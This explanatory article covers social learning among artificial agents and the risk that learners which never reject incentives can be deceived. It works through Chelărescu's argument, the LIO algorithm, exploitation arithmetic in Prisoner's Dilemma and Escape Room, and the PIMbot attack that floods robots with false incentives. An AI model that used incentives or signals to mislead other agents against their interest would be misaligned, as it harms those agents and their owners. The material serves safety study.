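# Safety Risks of Social Learning When Agents Never Reject Others' Influence

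## How artificial agents learn from one another

Social learning among artificial agents is learning that depends on other agents. An agent may change its behaviour because another agent rewarded it or sent it a message, or because it watched another agent at work. Researchers first studied this mainly in small video games, with agents that learned by trial and error. More recently they have turned to agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In the review *Deception in Social Learning*, Chelărescu (2021) warned that an agent that never rejects another's influence can end up acting against its own interest.

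### Learning from reward

Most of this work rests on reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent learns from scores instead of instructions. The agent can be a robot, a drone or a player in a game. Everything around it is its environment, and *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) includes human beings in the environment. At each step the environment is in some state, which in a game with apples might include where the agent and the apples are. The agent observes all or part of the state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical score, called a reward, which can be positive or negative. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes.

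What the agent learns to maximise is its return, the sum of its rewards over an episode (one play of the game from start to finish). Later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that only the immediate reward matters when γ = 0. Future rewards count for more as γ approaches 1. At a typical setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for a little over a third of its full value.

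An agent learns by trying actions and shifting its policy towards those that preceded higher returns. It has to try some moves that look bad, or it would never find out about better ones. Researchers call this exploration. The agents trained this way in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) began by moving entirely at random, and their share of random moves fell gradually to one in ten.

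An agent learning alone can rely on its experience, because the same action in the same state has the same range of results next week as it has today. When a second agent is learning in the same environment, the results also depend on what that agent does, and its policy is changing too. In Leibo and colleagues' experiments, each agent treated the other as part of the environment, so from each agent's perspective the environment was non-stationary, meaning that it kept changing as the other agent learned.

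The best policy for one agent therefore depends on the policies of all the others, and Chelărescu writes it as a function of them. For example, whether a self-driving car should edge forward at a junction depends on whether the other cars have learned to yield, and those cars are learning from how it behaves. Methods designed for a single learner sometimes still work, but the usual guarantees that learning will converge no longer hold.

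### Social dilemmas

If all the agents in a game share one reward, they have no reason to work against each other. If one agent's gain is always another's loss, they have no reason to work together. Between these extremes lie mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Leibo and colleagues print, the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

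| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does. If both players reason this way, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

The four payoffs have conventional letters. R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3 in the table), P the punishment for mutual defection (1), S the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector (0), and T the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator (4). A game of this shape is a social dilemma when:

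- R > P, so that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
- R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats being the only one to cooperate;
- 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
- T > R or P > S, or both.

The last condition gives players a motive to defect, either greed or fear. Greed (T > R) means that a player does better by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating too. Fear (P > S) means that a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives, which is part of why it is so hard to resolve. Chicken has only greed, and the Stag Hunt has only fear.

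Fishing sparingly or maintaining an irrigation canal takes many small actions, and people can do more or less of it, but a table like this treats cooperation as a single choice. Leibo and colleagues therefore defined cooperation and defection in terms of policies instead of actions. For a game played over many steps, they class one set of policies as cooperative and another as defecting. Agents then play the game with each pairing, and their long-run returns give R, P, S and T. If these values satisfy the inequalities, the game is a sequential social dilemma. Classifying the policies takes some judgement, since researchers have to decide how aggressive a policy must be to count as defection.

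The payoff table becomes unwieldy with more than two players. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, replaced it with two curves that plot the average returns of cooperators and defectors against the number of players who cooperate. In a social dilemma, the return when everyone cooperates must be higher than the return when everyone defects, and higher than the return from cooperating among defectors. Defectors must also get higher returns than cooperators when cooperators are few (fear), when they are many (greed), or in both cases. This definition drops the rule about taking turns and is still the working definition in 2026.

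### Harvest, Cleanup and Escape Room

Much of the evidence on social learning between reinforcement learners comes from three such games. Two of them, Harvest and Cleanup, are standard tests. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes versions of both in a suite of nine environments built to speed up training.

In Harvest, agents walk around a grid and collect apples worth 1 point each. An apple grows back only if other apples remain close by. In Hughes and colleagues' version, an empty spot with three or more apples within two squares has a 5% chance of regrowing at each step. The chance is 2% with two neighbours, 0.5% with one, and zero with none, so the average wait rises from 20 steps with three or more neighbours to 200 with one. A group that leaves some apples in the dense patches can keep collecting throughout the 1,000-step episode, while a group that takes every apple early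 has nothing left to collect. But any apple that one agent leaves can be taken by another.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, but their growth depends on a river some distance away. Waste builds up in the river, and apples appear more slowly as it does. Once waste covers 40% of the river, no apples appear. Every episode starts in that condition, so some agent has to clean the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent at the river can't collect apples, so each agent does best if the others clean. In both games, Hughes and colleagues also gave the agents a beam for fining one another, which took 1 point from the agent using it and 50 from the target.

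The Harvest and Cleanup games remain hard for recent language models. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang et al., 2026) tested eight of them on harder variants with hidden rules, in teams of five that could watch one another but not talk. In the Harvest variant, every team emptied the orchard before time ran out, though a team of five copies of Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model tested, made its orchard last much longer than the others did. Claude's returns depended on its teammates in both games, and in Harvest its behaviour did too. When a single copy played Harvest with four other models, it stopped waiting for apples to regrow, and its return fell to their level. "Apples held back mostly go to others," it wrote in its notes. In the Cleanup variant, a single copy kept cleaning while some of its teammates almost stopped, and it earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies.

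Escape Room is much smaller. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) devised it in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* to show why agents might need to reward each other. Two agents are in a room with a lever and a door. An agent that leaves through the door gets 10 points and ends the episode, but the door opens only while the other agent pulls the lever. An agent loses 1 point for pulling the lever, or for moving about while nobody is pulling it. The pair's best total is 10 − 1 = 9, and the agent that leaves gets all of the gain. With three agents and two needed at the lever, the best total is 8.

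Under these rules, an agent has no reason to pull the lever. Ordinary reinforcement learners, trained separately on their own scores, either stayed where they were or headed for the locked door. If the agent at the door can send the other agent 2 points for pulling the lever, the puller ends up 1 point ahead. The sender keeps 8 points even if the 2 points come out of its own score.

### Two meanings of social learning

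The term "social learning" comes from the study of animals and people, where it means learning by observing others. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of fish that find safe feeding places in unfamiliar water by noticing where other fish gather. The feeding fish need not intend to teach. Biologists and psychologists have catalogued at least 25 rules for when and whom to copy, such as "copy the majority" and "copy the successful". Much recent work treats these rules as learnable from ordinary rewards, without a special instinct for imitation.

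Chelărescu's review uses the term "social learning" broadly, applying it to algorithms that let agents reshape other agents' reward functions as well as to agents that watch experts. His examples include agents that give gifts from a private budget, agents that learn what to reward, and a planning agent that rewards and penalizes all the others.

The two meanings differ in whether another agent changes the reward that the learner uses to judge success. An agent that watches others still judges the result by the reward it gets from the task. Ndousse and colleagues note that if following a certain agent leads to low reward, the learner can learn to stop following it. In Yang and colleagues' design, one agent sends reward to another. The recipient adds this to its reward from the environment and learns from the total, so a point from a neighbour has the same effect on its policy as a point from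 an apple. This gives the sender more direct influence over the recipient than any demonstration would.

Between them, these lines of work leave three channels through which one agent can change another's policy.

The first is incentives, meaning rewards that one agent sends to another, as with the 2 points in the Escape Room.

A second way agents learn from one another is by example. A novice can watch an expert pick up a key and open a door that the novice might never have opened by chance, and then use what it saw. The expert sends nothing and may not know it is being watched.

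The third is messages. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), each agent chose a symbol at every step, and the others received it as part of what they observed at the next step. The symbols had no fixed meaning, so the agents had to learn how to use them. Language-model agents, by contrast, can already read and write. According to Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, they adapt to each other through the text in their context, without changes to their parameters. They may lose these adaptations when that text is gone, unless something stores it.

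The boundary between examples and messages is not sharp. One of Jaques and colleagues' agents in Cleanup learned to move only when it was going after an apple. Its neighbour, which could not see that far, could take the movement as a sign that an apple was nearby.

### Why designers want it

Agents can learn faster by observing one another. In *Learning Together, Better, Faster*, Barfuss, Tittel and Mann (2026) modelled agents that had to guess which of two hidden states the world was in from an unreliable signal. When the second agent to choose could see the first one's choice, the agents earned up to 14% more reward than they did alone. In most settings they also learned about twice as fast, but only if they had a reliable internal model of their environment. Without one, they still earned more reward but did not learn faster. Ferrarotti and colleagues warn that harmful behaviour can also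 spread faster among agents that learn from their peers.

Social learning is also attractive because it can prevent accidents. Agents make mistakes as they explore, and a car or robot makes them in the physical world. An agent that can see what happened to others need not repeat their accidents. Chelărescu adds that others could also reward it for avoiding a dangerous action.

A designer could avoid most of the dilemmas above by training all the agents together on the group's total score. Yang and colleagues object that this scales badly to large populations and that parties with their own interests may not agree to it. If agents can reward each other instead, they may cooperate without central control while each pursues its own return. Agents that used Yang and colleagues' method to learn what rewards to give came close to the best possible totals in the Escape Room, which are 9 for two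 agents and 8 for three.

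## The argument that unconditional trust is dangerous

In the Escape Room, one agent can get another to pull the lever by sending it reward. This works because the agent at the lever adds every incentive to the reward it learns from, regardless of who sent it or why. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that their recipients cannot reject incentives, and suggested that a more intelligent agent might accept only some, depending on how it judged the others' behaviour.

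Chelărescu based his warning on this feature. He observed that in older work on multi-agent learning, the reward function is part of the environment, so one agent can affect another's learning only indirectly, for instance by eating the apples it was heading for. Incentives let one agent affect another's learning directly. Yet most researchers had tested them on populations of identical or very similar agents. He asked what would happen if one agent were competing with the rest of the group and could still reward the others however it chose.

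### The premises

Chelărescu makes the argument in pieces across his review. Put in order, it runs:

1. Influence from other agents changes what a learner learns.
2. An agent with influence may have aims that conflict with the learner's.
3. The learner cannot tell when this is so.
4. The learner never refuses the influence.
5. Therefore, another agent can lead the learner to act against its own interest.

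In this argument, "trust" refers to a learning rule. An agent trusts unconditionally if others fully influence what it learns, regardless of their record or aims. The agent does not need to have any opinion of them.

The least disputed premise is that influence changes learning, since the purpose of an incentive is to change what others learn. Incentives too weak to do this could not mislead a learner, but they would also be useless for getting a lever pulled.

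An agent gains from misleading a learner only when their aims conflict, though a learner can also come to harm by accident, for example by copying an expert that has picked up a bad habit. Even identical agents can have conflicting aims. In the Escape Room, two copies of the same learner both score by leaving through the door, and each does better if the other stays at the lever.

Recognizing a hostile incentive would not protect a learner that still had to learn from it. The learner would be overpowered rather than tricked, but its policy would shift in the same way and it would lose just as much.

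Being able to refuse influence does little good for an agent that can't tell what to refuse. It could block all influence, which would shut out helpers along with deceivers, or it could block at random. To stay safe and still benefit from others, a learner needs some way to judge influence as well as the ability to refuse it.

The conclusion is only that another agent *can* do this, not that it would benefit, since it may lose more than it gains by misleading a learner. The argument also has a gap, because the premises show that another agent can change the learner's policy to suit itself but not that the learner ends up worse off. If the other agent rewards the learner for the change, the reward may make up for the loss.

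### What counts as deception

Chelărescu takes two definitions of deception from earlier writers. Bond and Robinson (1988) defined it as a "false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". Whaley (1982) defined it as a "distortion of perceived reality", which a deceiver can produce by hiding what is real or by deliberately passing on what is false.

Unlike Whaley, Bond and Robinson require that deception benefit the deceiver. Whaley's phrase also covers an agent that merely conceals something, which is harder to call a false communication. But Bond and Robinson's wording has an advantage for learning agents: it doesn't mention intention, and such an agent may send misleading signals simply because they have raised its return in the past.

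Under Chelărescu's working definition, an agent may deceive others by hiding its true intentions, or by deliberately convincing them that a suboptimal strategy is in their best interest. It is hard to check whether a reinforcement learner does this deliberately, because its policy may not represent what other agents believe. Researchers could drop that condition and define deception as hiding one's aims, or conveying something false, in a way that benefits the deceiver. They could apply this definition without examining the agent's internals.

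Incentives fit even this definition a little awkwardly. An agent that receives 2 points for pulling a lever does get those points, and they are not a claim that could be false. Concealment fits more easily, because the recipient sees the points but not the sender's aim. Points mislead the recipient mainly by creating false expectations. If the sender stops giving points once the recipient has formed a habit, the recipient will have misjudged the habit's value.

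Deception is also different from exploitation, which means leaving a recipient with a lower return, incentives included, than it would have had by learning alone. A deceiver might offer incentives large enough to leave its victim better off. A sender might also exploit a recipient without deceiving it, by openly cutting the incentives it provides.

Chelărescu also writes that, in a social dilemma, a deceiver can be thought of as establishing a cooperative equilibrium that is worse for the population as a whole. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent gains by changing its policy alone. This description concerns harm to the group overall, whereas his working definition concerns harm to the deceived agent's own interest.

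### The Harvest scenario

Chelărescu's only worked-out example is set in Harvest, a game in which apples grow back only near other apples. One agent has unlimited power to give rewards and uses it to get the others to "under-explore the environment", so they settle on worse policies than they could have found. The deceiver keeps most of the apples for itself and is free to deplete the orchard. The deceived agents take actions that could sharply reduce their own reward.

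This is a thought experiment, which he describes in a few sentences, mostly using "could" and "would". He trained no agents and reports no numbers.

The mechanism is still plausible, given how reinforcement learners explore. If a learner receives gifts whenever it stands still, its policy shifts towards standing still. By the time the gifts stop, it may be making too few random moves to find the dense patches and learn that it would do well there.

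The scenario is based on experiments in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020). Lupu and Precup put ten agents in Harvest and gave each one a "gifting beam", which split 1 point equally among all the agents it hit. They imagined exploration as one benefit of such gifts, since an agent could reward others for visiting a place that it was uncertain about or suspected to be unsafe. This is the opposite of rewarding others for staying put, but it isn't obviously kinder, because the agent that accepts the reward takes the risk while the sender gets the information.

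Lupu and Precup tried three rules for who bears the cost of a gift:

- **Zero-sum:** an agent can give as often as it likes, but each gift costs it as much as it gives.
- **Fixed budget:** an agent can give away 40 points per episode at no cost to itself.
- **Replenishable budget:** an agent starts with nothing to give and earns 1 point of budget for every 2 apples it collects.

None of these matches the scenario, in which giving is unlimited and seems to take nothing from the deceiver. Under the zero-sum rule, the deceiver would have to give up some of its own reward for every neighbour it kept idle. With a fixed budget, it could add at most 40 points to one other agent's return, or about 4.4 points to each of the nine. That might distract a poor harvester, but it would probably not hold a good one for long. The replenishable budget comes closest to a self-sustaining scheme, since an agent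 that had gained control of the apples would also have the most to give.

The agents also did not discover the scheme for themselves. They had largely stopped giving by the end of training under all three rules. Lupu and Precup attribute this to each agent's best response, which is to accept others' gifts and concentrate on apples. But the agents used standard learning methods, which make it hard to connect a gift now with a neighbour's changed behaviour many episodes later. An agent that used Yang and colleagues' algorithm, which takes the recipient's learning into account, would be a better candidate for the deceiver.

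To keep training manageable, Lupu and Precup made the agents indistinguishable from one another. Even if a recipient had been able to refuse gifts, it could not have learned to refuse them from one particular neighbour, because it could not tell its neighbours apart.

### Three ways of counting the loss

Chelărescu writes that a deceived agent in the Harvest scenario could significantly reduce "its own collective reward", which is ambiguous. "Its own" suggests the rewards that one agent accumulates, and "collective" may be a slip for "collected", since earlier in the review he describes an agent's goal as maximising its "long-term collected reward". But researchers in this field, including Jaques and colleagues, generally use "collective reward" for the group's total, and Chelărescu uses "collective return" in that sense elsewhere.

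An invented example shows how much the two readings can differ. Suppose two agents play a game like Harvest. When they learn without incentives, each collects 6 apples per episode, worth 1 point apiece. Then one agent, the deceiver, starts rewarding the other, the learner, for keeping away from the trees. The learner ends up with 1 apple and 7 points of incentive per episode, and the deceiver collects 10 apples. Later the deceiver stops giving these rewards, and for a while both agents keep behaving the same way.

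| Points per episode | No incentives | Incentives paid | Incentives stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's environment reward | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Learner's return, incentives included | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Group return, incentives left out | 12 | 11 | 11 |

The learner loses 5 of its 6 points of environment reward as soon as its policy changes. Its return including incentives is 2 points higher while it receives them and 5 points lower after they stop. The group is 1 point worse off throughout.

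The group return also depends on where the incentives come from. If giving them doesn't lower the deceiver's own score, as in the Harvest scenario, counting them raises the group return to 18 while they last, even though the two agents together collect fewer apples than before. If the incentives are deducted from the deceiver's score, they cancel out, and the group return is 11 whether or not they are counted.

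Group return is the worst of the three at revealing a victim. If the deceiver had collected 12 apples, the group would have done better overall, with 13, even though the learner still had only 1. Jaques and colleagues found something similar in Harvest. When one agent failed to learn to collect any apples, the group's total became very high, because one fewer agent was over-harvesting the orchard. They discarded those runs and, as a further check, weighted the group's total by how equally the agents shared it. If a deceiver rewarded an agent for staying idle, the totals would look much the same as if that agent had failed to learn.

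The argument is better understood as a claim about the individual learner than about the group, because the scenario could happen exactly as described and still leave the group's total higher than before. Chelărescu (2021) takes this view in his later master's thesis, *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, and compares a learner's return, including incentives, with what it would have earned alone.

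By that measure, though, the learner in the example is not a victim as long as the incentives continue. It gave up 5 apples and got 7 points for them, which is a reasonable trade. A fully compensated agent may have no grounds for complaint even if the agent influencing it has concealed its aims. The argument therefore works only if the incentives are flawed, for example because they are worthless, withdrawn or misleading.

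Worthless incentives raise a learner's total reward but have no other use. Suppose someone built a learner to collect apples, and such incentives raise its score from 6 to 8 while its owner's harvest falls from 6 apples to 1. Whether this counts as harm depends on whether one considers the agent's interest, as its reward function defines it, or its owner's. The danger is greatest when incentives come from a separate budget and not from the giver's own reward. Lupu and Precup warned that such gifts add to the total reward in the game, and that a large enough budget could draw agents away from the environment's rewards.

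**Withdrawn incentives** harm the learner after the payments stop. In the example, 100 paid episodes leave the learner 200 points ahead of where it would have been alone. It then loses 5 points in each unpaid episode, so the gain is gone after 40. A deceiver that pays out of its own score falls behind first and gains later. It nets 3 points per episode while it pays and 10 once it stops, compared with 6 without incentives. After 100 paid episodes it is 300 points behind, which it recovers in 75 unpaid ones.

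The outcome then depends on how long the learner keeps up the habit. A learner that still explores will come across apples again and return to them, perhaps before the deceiver has recovered its payments. One that has nearly stopped exploring may stay on 1 apple for a long time, and in the Harvest scenario the deceiver pays the learner to explore less.

Misleading incentives can harm a learner even while the deceiver pays in full. Suppose the learner was collecting 6 apples when the payments began, but would have reached 9 with more practice. The 8 points it receives with the payments are more than it had before, but less than it would eventually have earned without them. The learner couldn't detect this loss from its own experience, since it never collected 9 apples. An observer could detect it only by training a similar agent without incentives and comparing the two.

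### What the cited experiments support

Chelărescu presents several earlier papers as evidence that agents which rely on signals from others are vulnerable. What they support is narrower than that.

He reports Yang and colleagues accurately. They wrote that preventing an agent from misusing incentives to exploit others remains an open problem, and they suggested looking for answers in research on reward tampering, which studies how interference can corrupt an agent's reward signal. He bases his argument on this warning, but it concerns what might happen. Yang and colleagues did not set out to build an agent that misused its incentives.

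His account of Lupu and Precup is less exact. He says their methods require a very large number of opportunities for altruism, which could be unrealistic outside the laboratory. Lupu and Precup borrow this condition from biology, where it helps explain when animals will do each other favours, and they say reinforcement learning easily satisfies it because training runs are so long. They take a second condition more seriously, that agents must be able to identify cheats, and they leave open how to meet it in large groups. He represents them fairly on this second condition, which matters more for his argument.

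He goes furthest beyond the source with Jaques and colleagues, whose agents earned extra reward for influencing one another. According to him, they note that their methods introduce an additional risk of deception. The main text of their paper makes a more limited point. They argue that a speaker gains nothing by lying to listeners it meets repeatedly, because they would stop responding to it, but that this may not hold when agents interact only once. They also acknowledge that an agent might influence others uncooperatively through its actions rather than its messages.

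They argue that messages can be trusted because the listener is free to ignore any symbol that does not help it. The listener learns how to act from the environment's reward alone. It does not trust unconditionally, so the argument that unconditional trust is dangerous does not apply to it as it stands. The same reasoning shows that a speaker has a reason to be honest only if its listeners can stop listening. An agent that never rejects influence gives the speaker no such reason.

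Chelărescu also draws on Hughes and colleagues' finding that agents with a sense of guilt can be exploited by agents without one. He infers that populations may need to be homogeneous, and that an agent incapable of deception should be vulnerable to it. The second claim doesn't follow, because a learner that could detect or ignore false signals would have some protection even if it couldn't send any itself.

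*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) shows that an attack on one agent can make its whole team lose. The researchers trained a team of five units to fight another five in the strategy game StarCraft II. Training was centralised, meaning that the units could pool their information while they learned, and afterwards each acted on its own observations. To attack a single unit, the researchers first used reinforcement learning to find which of its actions would hurt the team most. They then altered the numbers describing its surroundings just enough to make it choose those actions. The team's average reward fell from 20 to 9.4, and its win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%.

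The unit that Lin and colleagues steered in this way behaved much as it did when they controlled it directly. It left its team at the start of the battle and hid until the others were nearly beaten. Even when they simply made the same unit act at random, the team won only 3.4% of its games. Most of the drop in the team's win rate therefore reflects how heavily it depended on every member.

Chelărescu reasons that centralised training offers fewer openings for manipulation than social learning does, so if a centrally trained team can fail this badly, there is even more reason to worry about social learners. Lin and colleagues' experiment is only indirect evidence for that, because it involved no incentives and no deceptive teammate, and the team had finished learning before the attack began. It does show that an agent which acts on information it cannot check can do great damage to its own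 side. But the attackers in the experiment could read the unit's internal parameters and rewrite what it observed at every step. A deceiver in Harvest could do neither, and would have to send rewards and wait for its victim to learn from them.

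## How incentives from others change a learner's behaviour

An agent gains from rewarding a neighbour only if the rewards change what the neighbour learns, and this change may take many episodes to appear. Yang and colleagues designed Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), an algorithm that accounts for this delay. LIO is a kind of opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its actions to influence how another agent learns. An LIO agent has a policy for acting in the game and a separate incentive function that sets how much reward it sends to each of the other agents. The same agent can both give and receive rewards.

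### How a giver learns what to pay

Training repeats a short cycle. The agents play an episode, and the recipients update their policies. The agents then play another episode with the new policies, and each giver adjusts its incentive function based on how well it did in that episode.

At each step, a recipient j gets its environment reward plus whatever the other agents send:

rⱼ = eⱼ + Σᵢ mᵢⱼ

Here eⱼ is agent j's environment reward and mᵢⱼ is the incentive it receives from agent i. Agent i sees what agent j does before setting the incentive, so it can reward pulling the lever and give nothing for standing still. Incentives can't be negative. Yang and colleagues capped them at 3 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 points in both the Escape Room and Cleanup. They judged these amounts enough to outweigh any penalty or lost opportunity from cooperating.

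The recipient learns by policy gradient, a standard method that makes an action more likely the better the return that followed it:

θⱼ′ = θⱼ + β Σₜ Gₜ ∇log πⱼ(aₜ | oₜ)

The parameters θⱼ of the recipient's policy are the adjustable numbers in its neural network. Moving them in the direction ∇log πⱼ makes the chosen action aₜ more likely, given the observation oₜ. The learning rate β scales the size of the move. The return Gₜ, counted from step t onwards, includes incentives at full value because Yang and colleagues' recipients "cannot reject an incentive".

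After the second episode, the giver adjusts its incentive function to raise this quantity:

Jᵢ = (giver's environment return in the second episode) − α × (incentives it sent in the first)

The giver works out how to adjust its incentives by multiplying their effect on the recipient's new parameters by the effect of those parameters on the giver's own environment return. Calculating the first effect requires the recipient's parameters and learning rule, which the standard version of LIO can access directly. A decentralised version estimates the parameters from the recipient's past actions. It learned more slowly but still solved the Escape Room with both two and three agents.

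The weight α, which sets the penalty for giving rewards, proved hard to choose. If it is too high, the penalty drives rewards to zero before the recipient has had time to respond. If it is zero, a giver may hand out rewards that serve no purpose.

Jᵢ does not include the recipient's return. The giver makes the recipient better off only to the extent that doing so changes the recipient's behaviour in ways useful to the giver, and the cost term discourages giving more reward than this requires.

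### What the payments achieve

LIO agents came close to the best possible totals in the Escape Room. Yang and colleagues also tested ordinary reinforcement learners in this game, giving them an extra action that sent a reward. Those agents sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely from run to run because they did not account for the delay between sending a reward and its effect.

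In Cleanup, one of two LIO agents stayed at the river and cleaned, while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their combined return was close to that of a pair that Yang and colleagues trained centrally on their joint score. Ordinary learners also cleaned the river, but then both went after the apples.

The cleaner's dependence on its partner caused problems even here. Around episode 30,000 of one experiment, an agent that had been cleaning reliably stopped for a while. Yang and colleagues explain that because agents keep exploring, a recipient sometimes gets incentives for the wrong action and changes its behaviour. They also tested the apple collector's incentive function on scripted partners. For much of training, it gave far more reward for successful cleaning than for a cleaning shot that missed. After 40,000 episodes it rewarded misses too, probably because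 the collector's real partner had stopped missing. A recipient that started learning then would have received rewards for useless work, even though the collector had no hostile aim.

Incentives are an unusually easy form of help to learn from, because the learner receives them as reward at the same step as the behaviour they target. By contrast, *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) studied help that the beneficiary never sees. Agents shared one key, and each had to put it down for the others after opening its own door. Every algorithm first tried earned the group's bonus less often than agents acting at random.

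### Paying a learner to cooperate with a defector

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows exactly how large an incentive has to be. Yang and colleagues used these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Suppose the giver pays c when the recipient cooperates and d when it defects. Cooperating costs the recipient 1 point whatever the giver does, since it scores −1 instead of 0 or −3 instead of −2. If p is the recipient's probability of cooperating, one exact policy-gradient update gives:

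p′ = p + k(c − d − 1)

The constant k is the learning rate divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. The recipient therefore moves towards cooperation whenever c exceeds d by more than 1. The giver gains 2 points each time the recipient cooperates, scoring −1 instead of −3 or 0 instead of −2. Each of the giver's updates raises c and lowers d.

When two agents can each give the other rewards, each rewards the other for cooperating, and Yang and colleagues proved that they converge to mutual cooperation. The proof leaves out the cost of giving rewards, and in the matching experiment they set α, the weight on that cost, to zero.

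They also paired an LIO agent with an ordinary policy-gradient learner, which could receive incentives but not send any. The LIO agent ended up defecting while the learner cooperated. Excluding incentives, the group return was close to −3 a round, better than the −4 from mutual defection. But the learner's environment reward was the worst in the table.

An incentive of 1.1 is enough to produce this outcome. The table shows what each agent would then score per round, incentives included.

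| | Learner | Giver, if giving is free | Giver, if it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect, no incentive | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Learner cooperates for 1.1 | −1.9 | 0 | −1.1 |
| Learner still cooperates, payment stopped | −3 | 0 | 0 |

While the incentives last, the learner earns 0.1 points a round more than under mutual defection. It isn't being exploited, although a giver whose incentives come out of its own reward still keeps nine-tenths of the joint gain. Once the incentives stop, the learner earns 1 point a round less than under mutual defection, so a single round without them cancels the benefit of ten earlier rounds.

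### How long the habit outlasts the payment

Under the exact equation, the habit should disappear quickly. A payment of 1.1 pushes p upwards with a strength of 0.1, and without any payment p falls with a strength of 1. If the giver always defects, and pays 1.1 until a learner that always defected always cooperates, the learner would then unlearn the habit in a tenth of the time it took to acquire it once the payments stopped. The learner's losses while p fell would exactly cancel its gains while p rose.

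Learners with neural networks can keep the habit for much longer. Their networks assign a preference to each action and convert these preferences into probabilities. With two actions, the average update to the preferences is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of cooperating. At 99% cooperation, the update is about a twenty-fifth as large as at 50%, because a learner that rarely defects has few chances to discover that defecting now scores higher. A lower learning rate slows recovery further because each discovery changes the policy less.

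A learner can also find out through random exploration, but in Yang and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma experiments the exploration rate fell to its minimum within the first 5,000 of 60,000 episodes. At that minimum, a learner with a policy of always cooperating would still defect in 0.5% of rounds, or about once every 40 episodes of five rounds each.

Yang and colleagues did not switch off the incentives in this game, but in an appendix they report a similar loss in a lopsided version of the Escape Room. One agent could use only the door and the other only the lever. Moving to the lever loses a point, so when the lever agent's partner was an ordinary learner, the lever agent learned to stay where it was and score 0. When its partner was an LIO agent, it learned to pull the lever, and the pair's combined return came close to 9. But the lever agent's own average return, including incentives,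 was between −1 and 0.

This is small-scale exploitation, though nobody designed the giver to exploit. Yang and colleagues explain that the giver did not have to keep giving more than 1 point. Early incentives had made the recipient more likely to choose the lever, and as it explored less, it might not go back to staying put even when the incentive no longer made up for the penalty. The giver that under-rewarded the recipient also predicted its learning more accurately than a cruder version of LIO, which used the same episode to update both agents and gave larger incentives than necessary.

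*Robust Learning with Private Information* (2025) proves that another party can use a temporary incentive to exploit learners that permanently discard actions which seem inferior. The other party offers free trades for one action until the learner has discarded all the others, then charges the maximum price for it. As the game gets longer, the free period becomes a negligible share of it. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) treats the lasting influence of earlier payments on learners' behaviour as an obstacle for a payer trying to work out what the learners want.

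### False incentives in the Escape Room

LIO agents reward others for behaviour that helps the giver. In *PIMbot*, Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023) simulated robots that learned by LIO and added an adversary that deliberately abused the incentive channel. In one attack, the adversary sent the others an incentive of 50 whatever they did. This was five times the reward for leaving through the door and 25 times the cap that Yang and colleagues had set. The recipients had "no sanity check" on incoming incentives, so they learned from all of them.

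The robots sometimes escaped during the first 1,800 or so episodes, while they were still exploring. After that, their success rate fell sharply.

Nikkhoo and colleagues attribute this to the 50 points being so much larger than every other reward that all actions look equally good. They say the policy gradient then falls to zero, so the robots stop changing their policies. But if all episodes are the same length, a constant added to every reward cancels out on average and leaves the gradient from the environment's own rewards. The robots would still learn to escape, though with noisier updates.

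A simpler explanation is that the attack rewarded the robots for staying in the room. Under Yang and colleagues' rules, an episode lasts at most five steps, and leaving ends it early. A robot that receives 50 points at each step collects 250 by staying for all five, but only 60 by leaving on the first. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses of this kind can favour longer episodes. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that when episodes vary in length, adding a constant to the reward can change whether ending an episode is worthwhile.

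The fall in success also fits this explanation better. Robots with frozen policies would have kept acting much as they did at the start, when nearly random choices sometimes opened the door, so the sharp drop probably required their policies to change. A direct test would be to keep sending the 50 points until the fifth step even after someone had left, so that leaving no longer meant losing points. If the robots then learned to escape, the per-step bonus was the cause of the failure.

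The two explanations require different protections. Nikkhoo and colleagues suggest that robots could keep exploring independently of their arrangements for cooperating. That would help if the robots had merely stopped learning, but not if they earn more by staying, because they would explore and find that they do. Limiting the size of incentives would help only partly. Even with a limit of 2, a robot could collect 10 points by waiting for five steps, but would gain only 2 − 1 = 1 point by pulling the lever so that another could leave at once. The recipient would also need to check what behaviour the incentive was rewarding.

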